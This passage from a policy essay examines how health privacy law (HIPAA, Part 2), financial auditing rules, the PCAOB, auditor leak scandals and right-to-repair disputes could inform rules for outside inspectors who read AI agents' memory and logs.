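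The rule has six exceptions. It does not apply when a health care provider requests or receives information for treatment, when patients see their own information, or when they have authorised a disclosure in writing. It also does not apply to disclosures that other laws require, disclosures needed to comply with HIPAA's own rules, or disclosures to HHS for enforcement. The enforcement exception is the most useful for inspection because it prevents a hospital under investigation from using the rule to limit what it gives investigators.

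For other inspectors, the hospital may rely on a professional's statement that a request covers only the minimum, if the professional is its own contractor and the reliance is reasonable. It may rely on public officials' statements in the same way. This speeds up requests but depends heavily on the requester's honesty.

The legal route open to an inspector also depends on her purpose. HIPAA treats quality assessment as part of running a hospital only if its main aim is not to produce generalisable knowledge. An evaluator checking whether one hospital's agent books patients correctly could work as a business associate. If she mainly wanted to publish a study of medical agents, she would normally need the patients' authorisation or a review board's waiver to use identifiable records. Under eCFR's *§ 164.512 Uses and disclosures*, a privacy board that grants such waivers must include at least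 one member with no ties to the hospital, the researchers or the study's sponsor. AI companies outside health care generally do not have to consult any such independent person before they let an evaluator read users' conversations.

A hospital may also give records to a government "health oversight agency" for audits, inspections and investigations that the law authorises, without the patient's permission or a business associate contract. The term includes contractors who work for the agency. The rule does not cover investigations of a patient that are unrelated to health care or health-related public benefits, such as a search for evidence of tax fraud.

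Courts can limit officials who seek health records by other routes. Law360's *NY Judge Halts DOJ Bid For Trans Youth Medical Records* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge barred the Justice Department from seeking the records of transgender patients treated as minors, after a grand jury subpoena to the hospital system NYU Langone. The judge held that the government's investigation did not outweigh the patients' privacy.

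### Audits of addiction treatment records

The closest precedent for inspecting agent memory is 42 CFR Part 2, a stricter set of rules for federally assisted addiction treatment programs. A patient can lose a job over a record of drug treatment, or a prosecutor can use it against them, and patients who fear this may avoid treatment. But governments and insurers need to check whether the programs provide proper care and spend money honestly. Section 2.53 (eCFR) lets auditors and evaluators read identifiable records without patients' consent, and sets different conditions for reading and copying them.

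Inspectors who read records on the premises, without copying or forwarding anything, must agree in writing to limits on use and disclosure. They may work for a government agency that funds or regulates the program, another funder, an insurer, a quality improvement organisation, or a body that directly controls the program. The program can also admit anyone else it considers qualified.

Fewer people may take copies, because an inspector must be working for one of the listed bodies and the program's own judgement that someone is qualified is not enough. The inspector must also promise in writing to store and destroy the records under the security policies that Part 2 requires, and to follow record retention laws. Government agencies conducting audits required by statute or regulation may receive identifiable information if they cannot do the work with de-identified records.

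In an ordinary audit, the inspector may use identifying information only for the audit and may disclose it only to the program or other holder that supplied it. Medicare and Medicaid auditors can also share it with contractors who help with the audit. A court can authorise the use of the records to investigate the program itself. But if auditors received records without patient consent, section 2.62 bars courts from authorising them to disclose or use those records for a criminal investigation or prosecution of a patient.

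Part 2 bars the use of an audit to build a criminal case against the patients. An NDA cannot offer this protection because it does not override a subpoena. A comparable rule for agents would let an evaluator read a user's confession of drug use in a transcript without becoming a potential source for prosecutors. It would require legislation, since a developer and an evaluator cannot limit a court's powers by contract.

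Part 2's two levels of access would be easier to adopt. Illinois lets AI developers impose similar restrictions on auditors to protect trade secrets and security, whereas Part 2 uses them to protect the people in the records. Part 2 also lets a defined group of inspectors take copies when their work requires it.

Since a 2024 amendment to Part 2, a patient can sign one consent for treatment, payment and health care operations. Hospitals or contractors that receive the records may then generally share them under HIPAA's looser rules, but they still need a further consent or a court order to use the records in legal proceedings against the patient.

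### What went wrong at Change Healthcare

The largest known failure of this system happened at a contractor. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, carries claims and other data between thousands of health care providers, insurers and pharmacies. According to Nixon Peabody (2025), a law firm with many clients among the affected providers, Change detected a ransomware attack on February 21, 2024. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that criminals had used compromised login details to get into Change's systems on February 12.

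The attackers entered through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The HIPAA Journal gives a shorter period of access, February 17 to 20, which it attributes to the forensic investigation. It also reports Change's final estimate that 192.7 million people were affected, more than half the population of the United States. The estimate may count some people twice, because Change could not match every variant spelling of a name. The disruption left Change with $14 billion in backlogged claims, according to PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*.

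Notification was slow as well. The first notices to customers whose patients' data hackers had stolen went out in June 2024, according to AHA's *Reports*, a news item from the American Hospital Association. That was at least 86 days after Change confirmed, on March 7, that data had left its systems. HIPAA allows a contractor 60 days from discovery to give notice, unless law enforcement asks for a delay. In May, the association had urged UnitedHealth to notify patients on the hospitals' behalf, since the hospitals were legally responsible for telling patients about the theft even though it was from Change's systems.

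HIPAA had imposed the right duties on Change Healthcare, but the company's portal still lacked multi-factor authentication. The breach also shows how contractors concentrate risk. Each hospital shared only its own patients' data, but Change held data from thousands of organisations. An evaluator or log-analysis supplier that worked for several AI developers could create the same risk.

Tallying health data breaches by reporting organisation understates the contractors' share, because a hospital may report a breach that took place at its contractor. Even an accurate count of incidents would give the Change Healthcare breach the same weight as one affecting 500 people.

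In January 2025 HHS proposed to tighten the HIPAA Security Rule by requiring multi-factor authentication and encryption, with limited exceptions, and by making contractors confirm in writing every year that they had the required technical safeguards. The existing rule requires organisations to verify the identity of anyone seeking access, but it does not specify multi-factor authentication. It classes encryption as "addressable", which means an organisation can choose an alternative, or sometimes do without, if it documents why that is reasonable. Bourque (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, writes that the proposal responded to a rise in large breaches between 2018 and 2023, and that provider organisations criticised how far it departed from the original rule.

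The proposal has since stalled. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government reclassified it as a "long-term action" and moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) interprets the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finalise changes. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) cautions that such dates are planning estimates. Health organisations must meanwhile follow the existing rule, which still does not expressly require the safeguard that Change's portal lacked when it was attacked.

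### Records obtained under a false purpose

Health-data exchanges let a doctor retrieve a patient's history from other hospitals within seconds. In the disputes over these exchanges, hospitals sent out the records themselves because someone claimed to be treating the patients, whereas criminals broke into Change Healthcare. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the exchange frameworks leave checking requests to the companies that connect users to them, which must ensure that their customers have a proper medical purpose. Record requests made for treatment are also exempt from the minimum necessary rule, so a false claim of treatment can produce far more of a patient's record than an honest request for an audit.

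In January 2026 Epic, a major supplier of electronic health record systems, and several health care providers sued one of these connecting companies, Health Gorilla, and some of its customers. The plaintiffs allege illegal access to nearly 300,000 patient records for commercial purposes, according to a summary by The Sequoia Project. Wicklund (2026) reports further allegations that the defendants used fictitious websites, shell companies and fake provider numbers, marketed the data to lawyers looking for clients, and inserted junk data into records to make it look as if they were treating patients. According to TechTarget, Epic also alleged that one customer, RavillaMed, had a one-sided pattern of exchange with hospitals that was atypical for a genuine provider.

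Most of this remains unproven. Health Gorilla denied the allegations and criticised Epic's conduct, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Epic, Providers File Lawsuit Against Companies Allegedly Profiting from Confidential Patient Records* (2026), and in February it asked the court to dismiss the case. The strongest evidence so far comes from another defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, which settled in March. Fierce Healthcare's *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records* reports that the company admitted obtaining records by "asserting a treatment purpose" and supplying them to law firms.

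GuardDog's admission does not prove the case against the others. Epic accused SelfRx, a company that manages chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. It later dropped those claims, according to *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026), and SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records. If that is true, the exchange could not reliably identify who was using it or why.

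Epic was the defendant in an earlier dispute. In 2024 it stopped sending records to some customers of Particle Health, another connecting company, because it suspected that they were not treating patients. Particle sued Epic under antitrust law, and in September 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of its claims but let the central ones proceed. Landi (2025) reports in *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market* that the Texas attorney general has also sued Epic for allegedly monopolising the market for health records. Epic may be right about the misuse and still benefit commercially from controlling who gets the data. An AI developer that decides which evaluators are trustworthy has a similar conflict of interest.

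The claims against Health Gorilla include fraud, breach of contract and violations of a computer-crime law, but not violations of HIPAA, which gives neither patients nor companies a right to sue. Patients can complain to HHS, but most would never learn that a stranger had requested their records.

### The cost of withholding too much

Critics object that rules like these lead institutions to withhold information they could lawfully share. A hospital can get into serious trouble for disclosing too much, while the harm from disclosing too little usually falls on someone else, so staff who do not understand the rules have good reason to refuse requests.

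In late 2013, during an opioid epidemic, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid began removing claims related to substance use from the files it gave researchers. It had concluded that Part 2 did not let it share them. Austin Frakt and Nicholas Bagley wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 that the removals covered about 4.5% of inpatient Medicare claims and 8% of inpatient Medicaid claims. HHS changed the rule in 2017 so that agencies and insurers that held these records could share them for research.

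In 2021 HHS proposed an exception to the minimum necessary rule for coordinating the care of individual patients, partly because uncertainty about the rule discouraged organisations from sharing information. Inside Privacy (2026) lists a final rule on coordinated care and regulatory burdens among HHS's plans for 2026.

Defenders of the rule can reply that it permits more sharing than people assume. It requires only reasonable efforts, exempts treatment, and allows disclosure of even a whole record if someone justifies the need. Much of the withholding may therefore come from fear and one-sided penalties. Congress addressed the penalties in 2016 with a law against "information blocking", which means unreasonably obstructing access to health data. Some technology companies and exchanges can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

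The reply works better for hospitals than it would for AI developers. A developer handing logs to an auditor is always the subject of the inquiry, while a hospital sharing records with another hospital rarely is, so the developer has more reason to use a minimization rule as an excuse to withhold them. HIPAA avoids this problem for HHS investigators by exempting disclosures to them from the minimum necessary rule. A rule for agent memory would need a similar exemption, or a neutral party to decide what the inspector needs, together with a penalty for unjustified refusal.

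### What carries over to agent memory

The flow-down of duties to subcontractors, direct liability and the ban on using audit records to prosecute patients depend on who handles the data and why, so they would work just as well for data that are not medical. AI companies could adopt some of these rules now by contract. A developer could require every evaluator to pass its duties on to subcontractors and to destroy its copies of the data when its work ends. Binding a subcontractor that never signed an agreement would require legislation.

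The first difficulty is that HIPAA depends on a regulated institution at the top of the chain. If Dana Reyes downloads the booking assistant herself, the clinic has not hired the booking company, and the company is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. HIPAA would not apply to the assistant's guess about her father's dementia, although it would protect the same sentence in the clinic's files. Part 2 has the same limit, because a person who tells a general-purpose assistant about a relapse does not become a patient of a treatment program by doing so. A law for agent memory would have to attach duties to inspecting the records, whoever holds them.

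The minimum necessary rule is also easier to apply to records with fixed fields than to free text. A hospital can give a billing clerk the billing codes and withhold the test results. The assistant's note puts a diagnosis, a password and a price in one short paragraph, and software would have to interpret the text to separate them. Doctors' free-form notes pose the same problem, but hospitals can at least keep them separate from the bills.

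HIPAA's standard list for de-identifying records fits agent memory poorly. It names 18 kinds of identifier to remove, including names, account numbers and all dates more specific than a year. Applied to the Reyes note, it would remove the names and the date "14 March", which a technician investigating a booking on the wrong day would need. It would leave the missed neurology visits and two trade secrets, the clinic's partner rate and the developer's test build.

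Another HIPAA option, the "limited data set", would suit the technician better. It omits names, phone numbers and other direct identifiers but can keep dates. Hospitals may share it for research, public health or their own operations if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone. Combining partial removal with an agreement makes sense for records that nobody can fully anonymise. For agent memory, the list of identifiers to remove would need additions such as passwords and confidential prices.

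The mixing of many people's data may be the hardest problem. A medical chart may mention relatives, but the hospital knows which patient it is for, and that patient can ask for a copy and must be told about a breach. The assistant filed its note under Dana's account, although the most sensitive statement in it is about Luis, and the booking company may have no address for him. When a hospital lacks current contact details for ten or more patients after a breach, HIPAA lets it post a notice on its website for 90 days or use major local media, with a free telephone number for questions. Former patients might recognise the hospital's name in such a notice, but for a similar notice to reach Luis, he would have to realise that an assistant he had never used might have written about him.

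## How financial auditors combine secrecy with a duty to report

Like inspectors covered by HIPAA, financial auditors face limits on what they may do with the records they open, but the law sometimes also requires them to disclose what they find. The auditor of a listed company may examine almost anything that bears on the accounts, including contracts, bank records, payroll files and board minutes. The auditor keeps nearly all of this secret and publishes only a short report, mainly an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. But if the company has broken the law and refuses to correct the problem, American law can require the auditor to tell the regulator.

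Companies tolerate this scrutiny partly because the law requires listed companies to be audited, and partly because they trust auditors to keep confidential whatever they have no duty to report. Court (2026) told legislators, in a statement for the Australian companies regulator ASIC (*Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services, Ethics and Accountability*), that a company must be able to "make itself vulnerable to its auditor". An AI developer that opens its logs exposes both itself and its users to a similar risk.

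### What accountants may disclose and use

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) is the main professional association for American accountants, and many states draw on its code when they license accountants. Section 1.700 of its *Code of Professional Conduct* (2026) forbids accountants in public practice from disclosing confidential client information without the client's specific consent. The rule has four exceptions. Accountants must still follow professional standards, so they cannot approve misleading accounts to protect a secret. They must obey valid subpoenas and other laws. They may open their files to authorised reviewers of their work, and they may file complaints with disciplinary bodies or answer those bodies' questions.

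The code also explains how the rule applies to particular cases, and several of these resemble the inspection of an agent:

- **Someone else pays.** If a company hires an accountant to prepare its executives' tax returns, the company and the executives are separate clients. The accountant may not show the company an executive's information without that executive's consent. Under an equivalent rule, a technician whom an employer hired to repair its staff's AI assistants could not tell the employer what a worker had confided to one.
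- **Outside suppliers.** Before passing client information to a supplier, the accountant must either get the client's consent or sign a confidentiality contract and gain reasonable assurance that the supplier can protect the information. An inspector who sends logs to another company's language model for scanning would face the same choice.
- **Studies and benchmarks.** The accountant needs consent to use confidential information in a published study, even if the study does not name the client.

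These rules protect clients, who can waive them. The executives are protected because the accountant is working for their benefit. Luis Reyes would be less protected, like an employee whose diagnosis appears in a payroll file. The auditor must keep the diagnosis confidential, but under this rule the company, rather than the employee, can consent to its disclosure. The code also doesn't require an accountant who receives a subpoena to warn the client.

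The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code that professional bodies in many countries adopt or adapt. Subsection 114 of IESBA's *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2023) allows accountants to disclose confidential information when the law requires it, when the client authorises it and the law permits it, or when they have a professional duty or right to disclose. That duty or right includes disclosure for quality reviews, for regulators' inquiries and in the accountant's own defence in court.

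The IESBA code also bars accountants from using confidential information for their own advantage or a third party's. Section 1.700 of the American code focuses on disclosure, and its explicit ban on exploiting information applies mainly to people who review other accountants' work. The difference matters because an inspector can misuse a secret without telling anyone. An evaluator who learned of an unreleased model from an agent's log could trade shares on that knowledge or use it to win work from a rival developer.

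*Protecting client confidentiality* (Wales, 2026) explains how ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute, applies the same principle inside a firm. Only colleagues with a legitimate need should see a client's information, and before using or sharing it, firms should ask whether the client would reasonably expect them to. The duty of confidentiality continues after the client leaves and can continue even after the information becomes public.

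### When an auditor has to speak

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out when the auditor of a listed company must go over its client's head. The procedure in the U.S. Code's *Audit requirements* has five steps:

1. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must determine whether the act probably happened and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
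2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell management as soon as practicable and make sure that the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit, knows about it.
3. The auditor must report directly to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, nobody has taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure would justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
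4. The company must notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, within one business day of the board's receiving that report, and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. The auditor may also resign, but must send the report anyway.

The statute protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they write in these reports to the SEC, and the SEC can seek penalties from auditors who wilfully fail to send one. Under SEC Rule 10A-1, which FindLaw reproduces, the company sends its notice to the SEC's chief accountant. The SEC treats these notices and reports as non-public investigative records.

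PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities* describes reports to the SEC as rare and cites the SEC's estimate that the extra paperwork would take all companies together five hours a year. The number of reports doesn't show why they are rare. Companies may be fixing problems early because they know what happens if they don't. Auditors may also be reluctant to decide that an act is material or that management's response is inadequate, since either decision could lose them the client.

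Section 10A covers only illegal acts, and an auditor reports them to the board and the SEC only if they are material to the accounts. If an auditor found that the booking assistant was choosing appointment times based on its guess about Luis's dementia, the auditor would have nothing to report to the SEC unless the practice was illegal and could cost the booking company a material sum.

The IESBA code covers more kinds of harm but requires less. Since 2017 it has required accountants who suspect that a client has broken the law to find out what happened and press management and, where appropriate, the board to correct it. If the response is inadequate, accountants must consider whether further action is needed in the public interest. They may then report to a suitable authority without the client's permission, unless local law forbids it. Reasons to report include serious harm to investors,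 employees or the public, and credible evidence of harm to health or safety. If a serious breach is imminent, accountants can report it to the authority immediately. The code does not cover trivial matters or personal misconduct unrelated to the client's business.

The AICPA's exceptions contain no similar permission to report in the public interest, so an American accountant who finds wrongdoing at a private company must usually keep quiet unless the client agrees or a law requires disclosure.

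### The Supreme Court on auditors' papers

The oil company Amerada Hess and its auditor, Arthur Young, tested whether an auditor could keep its papers from the government. While reviewing the company's taxes, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found $7,830 in questionable payments from a special account and opened a criminal investigation. It then demanded Arthur Young's tax accrual workpapers, in which the auditor had assessed whether the company had set aside enough money for taxes it might still owe. Amerada Hess told Arthur Young not to hand them over.

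These papers are unusually useful to a tax inspector. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in a later case, *Textron Inc. v. United States*, they contain an item-by-item analysis of the company's tax position and the auditor's judgement of whether it is correct. A federal appeals court had sided with Arthur Young, reasoning that companies would tell their auditors less if the IRS could read the papers.

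In 1984 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that protection. Chief Justice Warren Burger distinguished lawyers, who are their clients' confidential advisers and advocates, from auditors, who owe ultimate allegiance to a company's creditors, shareholders and the investing public when they certify its public accounts. He answered the argument about candour by saying that a company had a strong reason to cooperate with its auditor, since it could not expect a clean audit opinion if it withheld information. The SEC or private plaintiffs in a securities case could already get the papers, so the Court saw no reason to give the IRS less power.

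Some documents in an auditor's files can still be protected after the ruling. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the government cited *Arthur Young* in the 2010 Dow Chemical case to argue that a memo by the auditor Deloitte could not be lawyers' work product. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the memo could be protected if it recorded the thinking of Dow's lawyers.

Burger's answer about candour is weaker for AI companies. A listed company needs its audit opinion, but most AI developers can release a model without an outside evaluator's approval. They can therefore respond to the risk of disclosure by showing evaluators less. The IRS sought Arthur Young's papers to investigate the audited company itself. A rule modelled on Part 2's protection for patients could shield users and still let authorities obtain an evaluator's papers to investigate the developer.

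### Keeping the evidence for seven years

In 2001 employees of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen destroyed large numbers of documents about the failing energy company Enron. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers for seven years. The Act made it a crime to wilfully destroy these papers, punishable by up to ten years in prison. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers, inspects and disciplines these auditors under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

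The PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, AS 1215, requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what work was done, who did it, who reviewed it, and what evidence supported each conclusion. Once the file is complete, the auditor may add to it but not remove anything. Each addition must carry a date, a name and a reason.

This conflicts with data minimization and with rules, such as HIPAA's, that require contractors to return or destroy records when a job ends. An evaluator who deleted every transcript after declaring an agent safe would protect users' privacy but make the finding almost impossible to check.

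AS 1215 eases the conflict by not requiring auditors to keep a copy of everything they read. An auditor who checks 60 invoices must identify them so that someone else could find them, but needs to keep copies or extracts only of significant contracts. An inspector of the booking assistant could likewise record the transcript's number, the relevant lines and the fault, and leave the note about Luis with the developer. This works only if the developer keeps the original, and some developers delete logs after 30 days. The inspector would therefore need the developer's promise to preserve the selected records, and a digital fingerprint of each one to detect later changes.

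### How the PCAOB keeps its own inspections secret

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they issue audit reports for more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if they issue them for 100 or fewer. Its staff read working papers that contain client secrets, so Congress had to decide how to treat information that a company had already given its auditor.

Under section 105 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, material that the PCAOB prepares or receives for an inspection is confidential, and plaintiffs cannot obtain it through civil discovery. The PCAOB may share it with the SEC and certain other authorities, which must also keep it confidential. But a court can still order the audit firm to produce its original working papers. AI evaluators' notes have no equivalent protection.

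The PCAOB's published inspection reports describe faults in individual audits without naming the companies audited. If the PCAOB criticises a firm's quality controls, it keeps that criticism secret for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem to the board's satisfaction. This gives firms a reason to fix problems, but for at least a year investors may not know about a weakness the PCAOB has already found.

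The PCAOB is still operating, though its future has been in doubt. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its duties to the SEC, but the provision did not become law. Its chair plans to revamp the inspection programme (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, June 2026). In June 2026 the board also proposed to drop some quality-control rules from 2024, including one that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

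The PCAOB has also restricted the naming of audit clients in settled enforcement cases, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026). In August it planned to close the office that represented investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it updated its agendas for standards and rules after its first public consultation on them (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB publishes agendas for setting standards and rules following first public consultation*). Brundage and colleagues want an AI oversight body modelled on the PCAOB, which is currently loosening some of its own rules.

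### The stolen inspection list

Auditors prepare better if they know which of their audits the PCAOB will inspect. In 2015 a PCAOB employee left for KPMG, a Big Four accounting firm, and took confidential information about planned inspections with him. Other insiders later passed on more. KPMG's American firm had done badly in earlier inspections, and its staff used the information to revise working papers for audits they had already finished.

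KPMG learned of the leak from an internal source in February 2017, told the PCAOB and the SEC, and dismissed six people, including the head of its American audit practice, according to International Accounting Bulletin. In January 2018 the SEC charged six accountants. Plus' *The big four* reports that three of them had worked for the PCAOB and had then joined KPMG or were seeking jobs there. An SEC official called the conduct "literally stealing the exam". In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training tests.

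The PCAOB's secrecy rules failed because its employees could benefit from breaking them. Evaluators of AI agents have a similar incentive because they hold secret test questions, and the developers they test are among their most likely future employers. A developer's promise not to look at the questions offers little protection if the developer can hire someone who remembers them. Evaluation groups could ask staff to report job talks with a developer, immediately remove those staff from that developer's tests, and replace the questions they had seen after they leave.

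### Government tax plans at PwC Australia

Peter-John Collins, a tax partner at PwC Australia, signed confidentiality agreements with the Australian government while advising it on laws to stop multinationals from avoiding tax. He shared the plans with colleagues, and PwC used them to find clients who wanted to prepare for the laws. Hawke (2024), in *Corporations and Financial Services Joint Committee Report*, told parliament that Collins had conspired with "perhaps 20 to 30 people" to make money from the information.

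Collins was a tax adviser, not an auditor, but he had promised to keep one client's information secret while his firm sold advice to others who wanted that information. The official penalties were small at first. Australia's Tax Practitioners Board cancelled his registration as a tax agent, barred him from reapplying for two years, and ordered PwC to train its staff better on conflicts of interest.

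The commercial consequences were far greater. After the details became public in 2023, the chief executive and other partners left. Kaye and Murdoch report that PwC also had to spin off its government consulting business, which it sold for one Australian dollar. The government could punish PwC this way because it was a major customer of the firm. Users whose conversations leak from an AI evaluator are not its customers, so they cannot punish it by cancelling a contract.

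### Client secrets at KPMG Australia

KPMG's Australian firm has since given a clear example of auditors misusing information from a client, the property company Lendlease. In June and August 2023, KPMG partners opened confidential Lendlease board papers containing information about audit proposals from the rival firms EY and PwC, according to People Matters' *What the KPMG Australia scandal reveals about leadership, culture and corporate accountability*. KPMG used the material in preparing a bid to audit Westpac, a large bank.

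Claims Journal's *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026) reports a further breach. KPMG's chairman told a parliamentary hearing in June 2026 that unredacted information about the telecoms company Optus had passed through an "ethical divider" to colleagues bidding to audit its rival Telstra. Such dividers are meant to keep teams that serve competing clients from seeing each other's files.

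A whistleblower raised the Optus allegations inside KPMG, but the firm considered them unsubstantiated after internal and external investigations. A law firm later found the evidence. KPMG told Lendlease about the allegations in May 2025, a year after the whistleblower first raised them, and its chief executive said he had not told Optus about the complaint. Lendlease has since ended its relationship of nearly 70 years with KPMG. The AICPA similarly lets American accountants decide whether to report most breaches of its code to those affected. HIPAA requires a contractor to tell the hospital about a data breach within 60 days.

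The consequences so far have fallen mostly on individuals and on the firm's business. *Former KPMG partners given period practising ban* (Santhebennur, 2026) reports that interim orders in August bar two former partners from running an accounting practice or acting as registered company auditors for a specified period. KPMG Australia's *Updated Action Plan* (2026) says the firm has also agreed to continue a pause on bidding for new federal work. Court says that ASIC can investigate individual company auditors but has very little power over their firms, and wants Parliament to change this and increase the penalties. InDaily's *KPMG scandal sparks wider probe into big four* (2026) reports that ASIC has since begun reviewing complaints about audit conduct at Deloitte, EY and PwC as well.

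KPMG Australia's *KPMG Action Plan* (2026) promises stronger barriers around audit bids, a clearer definition of the "business need" that justifies sharing client information internally, and written confirmation from partners that they are following the rules. Partners willing to misuse board papers may also be willing to sign a false statement, so barriers work better when they stop people from opening the file. The AICPA asks for much less when an accountant serves competitors, telling the accountant to emphasise to staff and clients that the rule forbids disclosure. An evaluation group with two rival developers as clients would need separate teams and storage as well as such a reminder.

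### Paid by the company they inspect

Financial auditors have the same basic conflict of interest as AI evaluators, since the company under inspection pays for the work. American law reduces this conflict for listed companies but doesn't remove it. Independent directors, not executives, hire the auditor and set the fee. The law bars audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and requires them to replace the lead partner after five years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms' audits.

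AI companies face far fewer restrictions in choosing their evaluators than other companies face in choosing financial auditors, even under the White House Accord. Financial auditors also share standards for judging evidence and materiality, whereas AI evaluators have not agreed how dangerous a finding must be before they report it outside the company. Financial auditors can lose their licence to practise, a penalty AI evaluators don't face because they need no licence.

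Developers could adopt several parts of the auditors' system now, using only a well-written contract. An evaluation agreement can forbid inspectors to use what they learn for any purpose other than the evaluation, set a deadline for reporting a breach to the developer and the affected users, and have inspectors record where evidence is instead of copying it.

A contract could also copy most of Section 10A's procedure. The AICPA allows disclosure with the client's specific consent, and a developer could give similar consent before an evaluation starts. If executives failed to act on a serious finding by a set date, the evaluator could go to the board and, a day or two later, to a named authority. The parties would have to agree beforehand on what counts as serious, because evaluators cannot rely on the auditors' test, which is whether an illegal act is material to the accounts. The evaluator's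 report could usually describe the agent's behaviour without quoting users' conversations.

Other protections depend on legislation. The developer can promise not to sue over such a report, but it cannot stop its customers or shareholders from suing. Neither party can keep an evaluator's notes out of court or take away a dishonest evaluator's right to practise. A developer that dislikes the reporting clause can look for an evaluator who will work without it, unless the law requires the clause in every contract.

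## What repair disputes show about technicians' access to private data

A technician who replaces a laptop battery may have the password to everything on the laptop but, unlike a financial auditor, usually has no professional licence that could be revoked. Manufacturers, repair shops and governments have argued for years over who may fix phones, computers and cars. Their dispute has produced some of the best evidence on how technicians treat private data and whether a manufacturer's approval makes them more trustworthy.

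### The case for restricting repair, and the case against

"Right to repair" laws require manufacturers to give owners and independent shops the parts, manuals and software that authorised repairers get. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition regulator, collected the arguments on both sides in *Nixing the Fix*, a report to Congress.

Manufacturers argue that a repairer with full access to a device can see its owner's pictures, emails, passwords and financial records. Microsoft told the FTC that independent repairers could also damage the hardware security that protects this data. CompTIA, a technology trade association, said that one badly repaired device can endanger everything else on its network, which would harm people who never chose the repairer. Manufacturers train their authorised repairers and can enforce contracts against them.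 A trade association for consumer electronics makers argued that its members could not be expected to remain responsible for a product's security if they had to let anyone alter it.

Repair advocates reply that authorised technicians see the same private data, so restricting repair changes who gets the work without removing the risk. They want the diagnostic software and security updates that manufacturers already share with their own networks, and they note that manufacturers profit from the restrictions. Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (*Closing Shop*, 2026) report that 88% of the independent mechanics they surveyed had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked the software for it. They add that General Motors sold driving data that ended up with insurers, which makes it harder for carmakers to claim that they protect drivers' privacy. All three work for groups that campaign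 for repair rights, and the mechanics they surveyed would gain from cheaper software.

The FTC found "scant evidence to support manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions". It found no empirical evidence that independent shops were more or less likely than authorised ones to compromise or misuse customers' data. It concluded that independent shops with suitable parts and information could control cybersecurity risks as well as authorised ones.

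The absence of evidence does not prove the two groups are equally safe. But the FTC had asked for data on the risks of independent repair, and the manufacturers, who wanted the restrictions, had a strong reason to supply it. When the FTC published the findings, it acknowledged that they rest mainly on public comments and on research others submitted around a 2019 workshop. Two commissioners also noted that the report did not fully analyse manufacturers' intellectual property rights.

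In July 2021 the FTC voted unanimously to enforce the law against repair restrictions more actively. In 2022 it acted against several companies, including the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson, over warranties that penalised independent repair, and in January 2025 it sued the tractor maker Deere. States have also passed repair laws. In *state law*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt, Bode cites a count of more than 50 repair bills in 22 states in 2026 but describes enforcement as nonexistent. A week later, Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) listed eight states with such laws and reported the first suit under Colorado's.

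### What technicians did with rigged laptops

The FTC had little data on how technicians behave when nobody is watching. Ceci, Stegman and Khan (2022) collected some in three Canadian cities for *No Privacy in the Electronics Repair Industry*.

Researchers first examined repair shops' policies. In August and September 2021, they asked 11 businesses to replace a laptop battery. A technician can replace and check a battery without opening the owner's account, but ten of the 11 businesses asked for the password. The three national chains refused to take the laptop without it, and one employee said they needed it for all repairs. Four smaller businesses agreed to work without the password but would not guarantee the result.

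None of the 11 repair businesses displayed a privacy notice. Six handed over terms and conditions, which made the customer responsible for backing up data and did not mention snooping. Two regional chains printed the customer's name, phone number and password on a label stuck to the laptop. Three of the five local shops put the password on a sticky note. When the researchers asked how the shop kept staff out of personal files, one technician called it "an honour system". The researchers also read the mail-in instructions of five laptop manufacturers. All five manufacturers asked for login details, and none explained how customers could protect sensitive files before sending the machine.

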